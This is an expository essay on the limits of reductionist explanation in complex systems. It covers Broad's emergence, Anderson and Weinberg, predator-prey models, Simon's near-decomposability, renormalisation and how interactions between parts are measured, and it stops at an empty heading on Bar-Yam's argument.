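# Explaining complex systems from their parts: the limits of reductionist analysis and the effect of more parameters

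## What does it mean to explain a system from its parts?

Reductionist analysis means explaining or predicting what a whole does from its parts and the relations between them. For example, one can explain the movement of a clock's hands by its springs and wheels, or the hardness of diamond by the way its carbon atoms fit together. Physics, chemistry and molecular biology owe much of their success to this approach. The doubts about it concern complex systems, which have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to derive from the parts taken separately. Cells, forests, economies and brains are examples.

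René Descartes gave the classic statement of this method in 1637. *The Humpty-Dumpty Problem* (American Scientist, 2011) recounts that he resolved to divide every difficulty into as many parts as he could, and then to work up step by step from the simplest objects to the complex ones. Most of the later argument is about this second stage. Descartes also argued that the body is a machine, and that the heart's motion follows from the arrangement of its parts just as a clock's motion follows from its counterweights and wheels.

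### Three claims under one name

People who argue about reductionism often mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three claims, none of which straightforwardly entails another.

Ontological reduction is the view that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, so two organisms that differ biologically must also differ physically. This is the default view among biologists and philosophers today. Vitalism, the older rival view that non-physical forces govern living things, is now mostly of historical interest.

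Epistemic reduction is the claim that someone who knew enough about a lower level could, in principle, deduce or explain the facts of a higher one. Philosophers of biology have debated this claim more than any other, usually by asking whether the classical laws of inheritance follow from molecular biology. Many came to doubt that these laws could be logically deduced from molecular biology, and turned to the looser question of whether molecular facts explain particular features of inheritance.

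Methodological reduction is the advice to study a system at the lowest level you can reach. A biologist can believe that a cell is nothing but molecules and still reject this advice. American Scientist's columnist does so, granting that the strategy has been phenomenally successful in biology and objecting only to the idea that no other strategy will do. The reason is that isolating a part of a living system discards information about how it interacts with other parts. For example, the same regulatory protein, acting on the same stretch of DNA, can have opposite effects depending on which other proteins are nearby.

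Many bad arguments come from confusing these claims. Evidence that a brain contains only ordinary matter does not show that anyone could work out its behaviour from facts about matter. If a molecular research programme fails to explain memory, that failure is not evidence that the brain contains something non-physical.

### Deducing a whole from its parts

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave a precise early statement of the epistemic question. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) wanted to clarify the dispute between vitalists and mechanists, and suspected that neither side had made its position clear. He considered a whole made of parts A, B and C in some relation R, and called its characteristic properties emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes. A mechanist about the same whole holds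 that this deduction is possible.

The phrase about other wholes is necessary because without it almost everything would count as emergent. Broad showed this with two taps. Suppose you know how much water each tap delivers per minute when it runs alone. Both together may not deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run slower when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the volume changes on mixing, even though each tap still delivers the same amount. Explaining a whole therefore requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and a law of composition, which gives their joint behaviour from their separate behaviours. Even in elementary mechanics, the law of composition comes from experiment. A velocity of 3 miles an hour and another of 4 at right angles to it combine to make 5, which nobody could have worked out from either motion alone.

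A clock is easy to explain from its parts because its law of composition is already familiar. A person who has never seen a clock can predict its behavior from its plan, having learned from other objects how springs and rigid bodies act together. Broad thought chemistry was different, because a chemist could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining silver chloride, not by studying silver, chlorine, or their other compounds. He did not think anything mysterious had entered the compound. Silver and chlorine combined in the right proportions and structure always produce the same properties. On his view, the parts and their arrangement determine the properties of the whole, but those properties cannot be deduced from the parts.

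Chemistry turned out to be a poor example, though Broad had hedged it with "so far as we know". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, his kind of emergentism lost favour soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry weakened the boundaries between levels. Some philosophers have since reopened even the chemical case. The point about composition does not depend on how that debate ends. Anyone who claims to have explained a whole from its parts has used a law of composition, and it is fair to ask where they got it and whether it holds for that whole.

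### Reducing to laws and building up from them

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) treated ontological reduction as settled among working scientists and fully accepted it himself. He rejected a conclusion that people drew from it, that only those who search for fundamental laws do fundamental science and everyone else applies the results. This conclusion relies on an unstated premise that he called the constructionist hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, someone who has the laws can start from them and rebuild the world. Anderson argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not give anyone this ability.

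His examples come from molecules and metals. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits at the tip of a pyramid above three hydrogens, which makes the molecule lopsided. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through to the other side, which it does about thirty billion times a second. Over time the molecule therefore favours neither side, just as the underlying laws favour neither. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of that rate, and nobody has seen a measurable rate of flipping in a still heavier one. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms, made by a living thing, keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but at some size a chemist has to stop reasoning from the symmetry of the laws and treat the molecule's shape as a fixed fact. Physicists call this broken symmetry. The most dramatic case is superconductivity, in which some cold metals carry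 current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it thirty years before anyone did.

Thirty years of failure is evidence about physicists, who eventually succeeded. Anderson's other argument is harder to dismiss. Abrupt changes of state are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. To derive such behaviour from the fundamental laws and a computer, one would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite piece of matter. In practice, physicists recognised the large-scale pattern first and then worked downwards.

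The best-known defence of reductionism came from the particle physicist Steven Weinberg, in The New York Review of Books in 1995. Weinberg was replying to other critics, including the physicist Freeman Dyson and the philosopher Mary Midgley, but his defence also answers Anderson's point. He distinguishes reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a research programme. A forecaster may well do better by thinking about cold fronts than about air molecules, but cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water vapour, which physics explains in turn. In his view, no laws of weather are independent of physics, and chains of explanation lead back towards a common source.

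Weinberg defended "grand" reductionism, the view that all other scientific laws trace back to a few universal ones, but not "petty" reductionism, the view that things behave as they do because of their constituents. He thought petty reductionism works in some cases and not in others. Einstein, for example, explained Newton's gravity with a new principle about space and time, not with a theory of what anything consists of. Reductionist analysis is much closer to petty reductionism than to grand reductionism, so even Weinberg's defense of reductionism leaves the success of such analysis to be decided case by case.

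That leaves less between the two men than their reputations suggest. Reviewing a book of Weinberg's essays, Anderson (2002), in *Facing Up*, put their disagreement at one per cent. He found the converging arrows of explanation comforting but thought science "more web than tree". Irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution turn up across many sciences and need not involve the details of the underlying fields, so he would not accept that biology and economics have no freestanding principles. On this narrower point Anderson seems to have the better of it. Natural selection works on anything that copies itself with inherited variation affecting survival. Physics explains why a given bacterium copies itself; it adds little to the account of why the better copiers take over. (There was money in the argument too. Both men had testified to US senators about the Superconducting Super Collider,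 the giant particle accelerator that Congress later cancelled.)

### Weak and strong emergence

Since Broad, the word "emergence" has acquired two senses. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are not deducible even in principle from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when they are merely unexpected. His example of the weak kind is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a simple rule about their neighbours. Shapes called gliders move across the grid, which few people would guess from the rule, though anyone can derive them by applying it. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, defines weak emergence without reference to surprise. On his definition, behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, but through interactions so complex that it has no simple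 explanation and must be simulated step by step. Whether strong emergence exists is disputed. Chalmers accepts one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds no role for it in contemporary science, while Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues for a strongly emergent kind of free will. This dispute rarely matters in debates about ecosystems, cells and computer models, where people usually agree that the parts determine the outcome and disagree about whether anyone can work it out.

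### Parts, state variables and parameters

A small example fixes the remaining vocabulary. Lynx in the Canadian forest live largely on snowshoe hares, and the Hudson's Bay Company kept records of the furs of both. Mahaffy (2010), in *Lotka-Volterra Models*, fits a standard pair of equations to the records for 1900 to 1920. Writing H for the number of hares and L for the number of lynx, both in thousands, the equations give each population's rate of change:

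dH/dt = a₁H − a₂HL

dL/dt = −b₁L + b₂HL

The parts here are the two populations, H and L. They are state variables, quantities that change as the system runs. The four constants are parameters, which stay fixed while the model runs and which somebody has to measure, guess or fit. Mahaffy's fitted values are a₁ = 0.48, a₂ = 0.025, b₁ = 0.93 and b₂ = 0.028. Mahaffy also fitted the starting values of H and L because nobody knew them exactly, which makes six unknown numbers in all.

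Without lynx, the model's hares multiply without limit, by about 60 per cent a year, and without hares, the lynx die off at about the same pace. When the two species are together, both populations rise and fall in cycles, as they do in the fur records, with hare peaks in 1903 and 1913. The cycles come from the terms containing HL, which represent meetings between the animals. This is the same point Broad made about the taps. A biologist who kept hares in one enclosure and lynx in another could estimate a₁ and b₁ as precisely as they liked but would learn nothing about a₂ or b₂, or that the effect of meetings is proportional to H times L. That proportionality is itself an assumption about how the parts combine, since it treats encounters as random. Isolated study usually misleads, when it does, because of such interactions, where the joint effect of two parts differs from the sum of their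 separate effects. It can still work, usually because the system is what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them.

### Predicting, intervening and explaining

Has the model explained the hares and lynx? That depends on what one wanted from it.

The model describes the data fairly well. Its typical error is a little under 4,000 animals, compared with hare peaks of more than 75,000. But it was fitted to those same years, and matching them is a much easier test than forecasting new ones. The equations, which Mahaffy calls caricatures, also leave out climate, the animals' ages, where they live and every other species.

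Even a model this crude can be useful to someone who wants to change the system. During the First World War, the share of sharks and other predators in the catch at the Adriatic port of Fiume rose from 12 per cent in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918, and by 1923 it had fallen to 11 per cent. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this by adding fishing to the equations. If fishing removes a fraction a₃ of the food fish and b₃ of the predators, the populations balance at (b₁ + b₃)/b₂ food fish and (a₁ − a₃)/a₂ predators. More fishing therefore means more food fish and fewer predators, and less fishing, as during the war, has the opposite effect. By the same algebra, a pesticide that kills both an insect pest and its predator can leave the farmer with more pests than before. One ten-year series from one port is weak evidence, and the argument assumes that the fish stayed near their balance point.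 Still, the model gives the direction of a counterintuitive effect without forecasting the catch in any particular year.

The model is also short enough for a person to grasp as a whole, a third kind of success that the others don't guarantee. In Bedau's weakly emergent systems, a simulation gives the right answer, but there may be no shorter way to reach it, a possibility called computational irreducibility. One can then predict the system's behavior perfectly without having a short explanation for it. Weinberg's example of cold fronts shows a different gap, between the concepts that forecast best and the laws that explain why those concepts work.

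Even a good short explanation answers only the question somebody asked. In *Physics and the Real World*, the cosmologist George Ellis (2005) gives three explanations of why an aircraft flies, all true at once: air pressure differs above and below the wing, a trained pilot is flying it to a timetable, and engineers designed it to fly. Ellis concludes that the higher-level explanations do not reduce to the lower ones. The example does not establish this, since a reductionist will say that pilots and engineers consist of particles too. It does show that an explanation in terms of air and wings takes the shape of the wing for granted. In Broad's notation, the shape belongs to R, the arrangement of the parts, which someone has to specify before the deduction can begin.

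### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph into a score for "cat". It consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The output goes to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random weights, runs the network on an example, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes all those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Large networks have billions of weights.

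In the terms used for the hares and lynx, a trained network's weights are its parameters and the numbers passing between its neurons are its state variables. During training the weights change too, so they are state variables of the training process. In a 1990 note, Chalmers listed networks of this kind, then tiny by present standards, among the core examples of emergence, by which he meant weak emergence. They involve no undiscovered law of composition of the kind Broad thought silver chloride required. The programmers wrote the rule by which the neurons combine, and anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and run it to get the output for any input. But this access does not provide a short account of why the output is what it is.

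## When can the parts be studied separately?

A complete list of parts, such as the weights of a neural network, is most useful when one can study a few parts at a time and ignore the rest. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the advantage with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly should expect to test about fifty billion billion of them. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can set one dial at a time and will need about five hundred trials.

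The faulty safe is easy to open because each click depends on only one dial. Few real systems have parts this independent, but Simon argued that many have parts independent enough to study separately.

### Near-decomposability

Simon's example of a nearly decomposable system is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, so heat moves easily within a room and slowly between rooms. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the building as a whole takes days.

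Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Room A starts at 10 and 20 degrees and room B at 30 and 40. The exchange rate is 1 between the cubicles of a room and 0.01 between matching cubicles on either side of the wall (the 10-degree one with the 30, the 20 with the 40). The temperature of the coldest cubicle then changes at the rate

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁)

and the other three equations follow the same pattern. Subtract the equations for two cubicles in the same room, and the wall terms cancel, because both rooms start with the same internal difference. What remains is a difference of 10e^(−2t) degrees after time t. Average each room first and then subtract, and the difference between the rooms comes out as 20e^(−0.02t). Differences within a room therefore vanish a hundred times faster than the difference between the rooms.

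| Time | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 34.1 | 35.5 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 100 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 300 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

From time 3 onwards, one thermometer per room is enough.

Simon summed up the theory in two propositions: in the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, it depends on them only through their aggregate behaviour. Both hold in this example. An engineer who ignored the heat passing through the wall and studied room A alone would predict 14.3 and 15.7 degrees at time 1, which is wrong by only 0.2 degrees. For time 100 the engineer would predict 15 degrees, but the room would be at 23.6. To correct the forecast, the engineer needs only room B's average. If B's cubicles had started at 0 and 70 degrees instead of 30 and 40, room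 A's average would have followed exactly the same course.

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) had shown that this holds generally. A nearly decomposable system behaves approximately like a set of independent subsystems plus one small system with a single variable for each subsystem. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the accuracy of this approximation to the strength of the coupling between subsystems and to how firmly each subsystem holds together. If the exchange rate through the wall were also 1, both kinds of difference would shrink at the same pace, and the room averages would never be enough.

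### Why Simon expected nature to cooperate

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all the systems one could think up. He nevertheless found them in most places he looked. The strong bonds that hold a molecule together typically take 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, hydrogen bonds about 10, and the remaining forces between molecules less still, so a chemist can usually treat molecules as units. The price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices of a few others and on some economy-wide averages. (He noted an exception for consumers, who are strongly linked to most industries at once.)

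Simon's explanation starts with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about a thousand parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes nine subassemblies out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. His assumptions give a figure closer to two thousand, because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and take ten. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number, which he said not to take seriously.

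In evolution, parts combine by chance, and the stable combinations last. A complex form can appear in a reasonable time if it has stable intermediate stages, but almost never if it has to come together all at once. Simon concluded that, among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

Simon's watchmaker argument explains why evolved things should contain subassemblies that were once stable by themselves, but it does not show that these subassemblies still interact weakly after a long history together. Hora's watch is finished when he joins the last pieces, but an organism keeps evolving, and selection can strengthen the interactions among its parts with each generation. Simon's direct evidence for weak coupling, such as the bond energies, is better.

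### When is a whole just the sum of its parts?

Weak interaction is one way for a system to be easy to analyse. The philosopher William Wimsatt asked what it would take for a property to be nothing more than the sum of the parts' properties. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions:

1. The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
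2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. The property stays the same when someone divides the system into groups of parts and puts it back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass passes all four. Rearranging the stones of a bridge does not change their total mass, removing one reduces it by the mass of that stone, the masses of the two halves add up to the mass of the whole, and no stone makes another heavier. (Strictly, the energy that binds particles together also counts towards mass, so physicists now apply the rule to mass and energy combined.)

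If the same bridge is a stone arch, its stability fails every test. Each stone stays up only because its neighbours press on it. If the wedge at the top is replaced with a square block of the same weight, the arch may fall. Removing one stone can bring down the whole bridge, and neither half stands without the other. Wimsatt's table includes a similar case, the stability of a pile of rocks, which meets only the first condition, and only if the swapped rocks are exactly alike.

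Very few properties pass. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room mixed than apart. Wimsatt also warns that a property can seem to pass when it doesn't. For example, amplifiers connected in a row multiply a signal by the product of their separate ratios, whatever their order, but only if none are connected in parallel and each is an ideal amplifier, which multiplies strong and weak signals by the same ratio.

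A property that fails these tests can still be explained from the parts. Engineers design bridges using the laws of mechanics and measurements of stone and steel samples. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate by themselves, but a circuit made from them can, and engineers can use electrical theory to calculate its frequency from the properties of the components. The biologist Richard Levins called such systems "composed". The components behave the same way in the circuit as on the workbench, so one can study them separately if one also has the wiring diagram. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, calls a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. This sense of the word is much weaker than Broad's and is fully compatible with reduction. The whole therefore need not be a sum of its parts, but a successful analysis does require that the parts keep their properties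 when joined and that the law of composition is known.

### Coarse-graining and the renormalisation group

Replacing two thermometers with one per room is a small example of coarse-graining, in which a few summary variables replace many detailed ones and still predict one another. Some summaries don't allow such predictions. If the wall between the rooms were perfectly insulated except for one gap between the 20-degree cubicle and the 30-degree one, the first flow of heat would depend on the 10-degree difference across the gap. Someone who knew only the room averages, which are 20 degrees apart, would expect twice as much. Once the temperature had evened out within each room, the averages would again be enough to predict the flow. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reports that Rosas and colleagues call a description informationally closed when it can be used to predict its own future without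 lower-level detail. Fluid dynamics is an example, since forecasting a flow does not require the positions of the molecules.

The renormalisation group, which Kenneth Wilson and others developed between 1965 and 1975, is a systematic way of coarse-graining. Physicists can model a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and tending to line up with its neighbours. They replace each small block with one summary magnet, work out how strongly the summary magnets must influence each other to keep the large-scale behaviour unchanged, rescale the grid, and repeat.

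For a single line of magnets the calculation is exact. Let K be the strength of the influence between neighbours divided by the temperature. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a line of the same kind with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If the strength K starts at 1, successive rounds reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Any other finite starting strength also shrinks towards zero, so the magnets look independent at large enough scales.

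Two- and three-dimensional magnets are harder. Each round introduces new influences, such as those between more distant neighbours, and the physicist must track many parameters and approximate. Near the critical temperature, at which a magnet loses its magnetism, most of these parameters are irrelevant, meaning that their effects die away over successive rounds. A few relevant ones grow, including the distance from the critical temperature. Materials that differ only in irrelevant parameters approach the same fixed point, a set of values that another round leaves unchanged, and they behave alike on large scales.

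This explains why some magnets and liquids behave alike near their critical temperatures. As these magnets warm towards their critical temperature T_c, their magnetisation shrinks in proportion to |t|^β, where t = (T − T_c)/T_c. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks by the same rule near the liquid's own critical temperature, with the same β of about 0.33. In both, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the quantity by about a fifth. According to *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger, 2018), β depends on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the shrinking quantity and the range of the forces, but not on which atoms the material contains.

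Because of this insensitivity, which physicists call universality, a model can match experiments and still be wrong about the parts. McKenzie gives the example of water. A model that treats the molecules as rigid bodies carrying point charges can reproduce the solid, liquid and gas phases, sometimes in impressive detail. Sloppy models, whose predictions hardly depend on most of their parameters, raise the same problem. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) points out that the standard form of the method assumes a uniform, symmetric system whose parts interact locally. A brain, with specialised regions and long fibres between them, fits these assumptions poorly.

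### Does renormalisation vindicate reductionism or replace it?

The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks that renormalization replaces reductionist explanation. He accepts that fluids and magnets consist of finitely many atoms, but he argues that explaining the exponent β requires an infinite correlation length, which is possible only in an infinite system. The correlation length is roughly the distance over which the parts fluctuate together. Anderson made a similar point about sharp changes of state. Margaret Morrison goes further and draws conclusions about what exists, since on her view universal behaviour rests on the fixed point and what happens in finite systems is in many ways irrelevant.

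Defenders of reduction accept that the mathematics uses infinity. John Norton calls fixed points "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties". Tarun Menon and Craig Callender point to a further theory that explains why one can treat a large finite sample as though it were infinite. Saatsi and Reutlinger, who describe these positions, also argue that explaining β means showing what would have made it different. A different number of dimensions would change β, and a different symmetry or a sufficiently different range of forces could too. All of these are features of ordinary finite matter. The explanation includes no claim about what would happen if the fixed point were different, so they treat the fixed point as a tool of calculation. They admit that this argument answers Morrison better than it answers Batterman. It remains open whether anyone can explain, from the atoms alone,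 why the space of possible models has this structure.

Distinguishing the claims from the previous section resolves some of the dispute. The derivation deduces the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their interactions, as epistemic reduction requires. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, sees no conflict between deducing a behaviour and calling it emergent, if emergent means novel. The derivation gives much less support to methodological reduction, the advice to work at the lowest level one can reach. Studying iron atoms in ever finer detail would not help determine β, because β does not depend on that detail. *Is higher-order physics different?* (2026) draws the practical lesson that renormalisation became central to statistical physics by removing variables, and that a field that invents a new microscopic rule for every new dataset is doing the opposite.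 Simon had already described the resulting position when he wrote that an "in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

### Choosing the parts

In all these examples, someone already knew what the parts were. In the building, the walls showed which cubicles belonged together. Suppose instead that an investigator had four thermometers but no floor plan, and paired each cubicle with its match across the wall. Under the same equations as before, the averages of the two pairs start at 20 and 30 degrees, and both are at 25 by time 3. Because of the wrong grouping, the investigator would conclude that the building's temperature had settled when its two sides were still almost 19 degrees apart.

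In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson describe two steps, decomposition and localisation, that guided much of the history of the life sciences. Decomposition separates a system into functional and structural components, and localisation assigns particular functions to particular structures. Bechtel notes in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that models built this way have been powerful in explaining basic metabolism and genetics. But Bechtel and Richardson also found points in the process where different decisions led scientists to different models of the same phenomenon.

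Wimsatt's conditions can help with the choice of parts, because a property may meet them under one division of the system but not another. One example is the frequency of gene combinations in egg and sperm cells. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, so the frequency of a combination depends on how the genes are arranged. Rearranging whole chromosomes doesn't affect it, which makes the chromosome the better unit for this purpose. Wimsatt also warns that scientists adjust their divisions and experimental conditions until the parts look well behaved, and then forget that they made these adjustments.

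A system may also have no good division into parts. Levins distinguished evolved systems from composed ones because the subsystems of an evolved system have developed together and may not be obviously separable. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, examines Bechtel and Richardson's challenge that these pathways lack the modular structure that part-by-part study assumes. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some good explanations in neuroscience use neither decomposition nor localisation. If they are right, not all explanation in biology works by finding parts and assigning them functions, though the method could still work wherever suitable parts exist.

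Simon also noted that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding, which would make the world look more decomposable than it is. He left open how much of the apparent order comes from this selection. The bond energies suggest that not all of it does, since chemists can measure a roughly tenfold difference between them that doesn't depend on what we find easy to understand. But in a cell or a brain, researchers have to look for the groups before they can measure the coupling between them.

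## Why do models of isolated parts fail when the parts are joined?

An investigator can find the right parts, measure each one accurately, and still get the whole wrong. Broad's taps are a simple case. Each delivers a known amount alone, but the two together may deliver less than the sum. The shortfall is an interaction, and anyone who can switch the parts on and off can measure it.

### Measuring an interaction

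Let Y be the output, and take four readings: with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither. The interaction of A and B is

Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

If each tap alone delivers 10 litres a minute and the two together deliver 16, the interaction is 16 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −4 litres a minute.

The last term matters when there is some output without either part. Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, uses the example of gene variants that affect height. Suppose people with neither of two variants average 170 cm, people with only the first 172, people with only the second 173, and people with both 178. The interaction is 178 − 172 − 173 + 170 = 3 cm. Without the last term, the 170 cm baseline would be counted once and subtracted twice.

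The same four readings can be grouped differently:

[Y(both) − Y(B only)] − [Y(A only) − Y(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of variant A in people who have B, which is 5 cm. The second is its effect in people who lack B, which is 2 cm. A study of A in isolation measures only the second effect, so its result applies to people with B only if the interaction is zero.

For three parts, the formula is

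Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(none)

The sign of each term changes with each part removed, a pattern known as inclusion and exclusion. What remains is a higher-order interaction, an effect of the three parts together that their single and pairwise effects do not predict. For example, if a lock opens only with three keys at once, and Y is 1 when it opens and 0 otherwise, then each key's own effect and each pairwise interaction are 0, but the three-way interaction is 1. Someone who tested the keys only singly and in pairs would wrongly conclude that they have no effect on the lock.

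The rule extends to any number of parts, and the output exactly equals the baseline plus all the effects and interactions of the parts present. Jansma calls a theory "reductionistic" if it keeps only the single-part terms. Most defenders of reductionist analysis would not accept that description, since they include the relations between the parts in the explanation.

Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. Two ideal amplifiers in a row, with gains of 2 and 3, turn a signal of 1 into 6. Their interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, but it vanishes if an engineer records the logarithm of the signal, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In other systems, no change of scale removes the interaction.

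### Redundant parts

Suppose two pumps supply a tank, and the output is 10 if either pump works and 0 if neither does. Removing either pump alone has no effect, but removing both cuts the output to 0. An engineer who added the effects of the separate removals would put the pumps' total contribution at 0, while one who added the outputs of each pump tested alone would predict 20. The interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10, and it stays negative on any scale that ranks an output of 10 above 0.

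A third pump makes the problem worse, because removing any two pumps now changes nothing. Each pump alone has an effect of 10, each of the three pairs has an interaction of −10, and the three-way interaction is +10, so the total is 10. With 20 such pumps, every group of two or more has a non-zero interaction.

The engineer can simplify this by recording failures instead of working pumps. The only effect is then a loss of 10 when all the pumps fail. The engineer can also treat the pumps as a single part called "water supply", but this leaves out the individual pumps. More generally, Jansma shows that the choice of parts determines the interactions, so the same system can look simple or complicated depending on how it is described.

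### How connection changes a part

The measured properties of many parts change once they are inside the whole, unlike those of the two pumps, each of which behaves the same way whether or not the other is running.

Feedback is one reason. Neither a microphone nor a loudspeaker howls by itself, but together they can, because the microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If each sound returns to the microphone at half its strength, a sound of strength 1 builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it returns at 90 per cent, it builds up to 10. If it returns at full strength, the sound grows until the amplifier reaches its limit and the system howls.

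Connecting two groups of genes in a cell can create feedback. When the first group makes a protein that controls the second, the second group's DNA binds some of that protein, leaving less for reactions in the first. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* (Gyorgy and Del Vecchio, 2014) describes experiments in the bacterium *E. coli* in which this binding changed the first group's response time by more than 40 per cent. It can also stop a genetic clock, a group of genes whose protein levels rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In simulations of one such clock, adding a few binding sites for its activating protein stopped the rhythm, and adding a few for its repressing protein restored it.

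Saturation occurs when a part's response levels off, often because something it needs has run out. Zhang, Goetz and colleagues (2021), in *Winner-takes-all resource competition redirects cascading cell fate transitions*, joined two genetic switches in *E. coli*, one that made cells glow green and one that made them glow red. Each had worked alone, and the researchers linked them so that each would help activate the other. Their model predicted that a rising dose of a sugar would turn on one switch and then both. Instead, most cells turned red and then, at higher doses, turned green, with the red switch off. Both switches used the same limited supply of protein-making machinery, and whichever got ahead left too little for the other. When the researchers removed the deliberate links, most cells turned red if both chemical triggers arrived together, but most turned green if the red switch's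 trigger came four hours late.

Compensation is a change in the remaining parts after one goes missing. Mice without the gene *Rpl22*, which encodes a component of the cell's protein-making machinery, still make proteins normally. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, explain that the RPL22 protein normally holds down a closely related gene, which becomes more active when RPL22 is absent. Compensation can also depend on how a gene is disrupted. Reducing the output of the gene *egfl7* in zebrafish embryos causes severe blood-vessel defects, but most fish with a mutation in the same gene have no obvious defect. Some related proteins increase in the mutants but not in the embryos with reduced output. Two laboratories studying the loss of *egfl7* could therefore get different results because the rest of the fish changed in only one experiment.

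Joining parts can also expose them to conditions that were absent when they were tested alone. For example, a resistor measured on a cool bench may end up next to a hot component. An added gene circuit can slow the growth of its host bacterium, and slower growth dilutes proteins more slowly, which changes concentrations throughout the cell. *A coarse-grained bacterial cell model for resource-aware analysis and design* includes both host growth and shared resources in its model, and reproduces two documented cases in which these effects made circuits behave in qualitatively different ways.

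The whole can still be analysed. Zhang and colleagues' model matched the experiment once they added competition for resources, and they got the sequence they wanted by putting the two switches into separate strains of bacteria. Gyorgy and Del Vecchio can calculate how a connected circuit will behave from its behaviour in isolation and a few measurable quantities, such as how tightly its proteins bind to DNA. In Broad's terms, these researchers had described the parts correctly but had to correct the law of composition. To do so they had to know or guess which interaction was missing, and when nobody can guess, the remaining option is to try combinations.

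### Counting the combinations

Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each part can be on or off, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and testing them all at a thousand a day would take about three years. Forty parts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take about three million years to test at the same rate.

| Parts | Tests to measure everything up to pairs | Tests to measure everything up to triples | Tests of every combination |
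|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 821 | 10,701 | about 1.1 trillion |

The workloads in the middle columns are manageable. An investigator who stops at triples can cover forty parts in eleven days, but will miss any interaction among four or more parts.

Measurement error further increases the number of tests needed. The three-way formula combines eight readings, so if each reading has an independent error of the same typical size, the result has an error about 2.8 times as large. A ten-way interaction combines 1,024 readings, so its error is 32 times that of one reading. To reduce it to the error of a single reading, the laboratory would have to repeat each test about a thousand times.

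### Bar-Yam's argument

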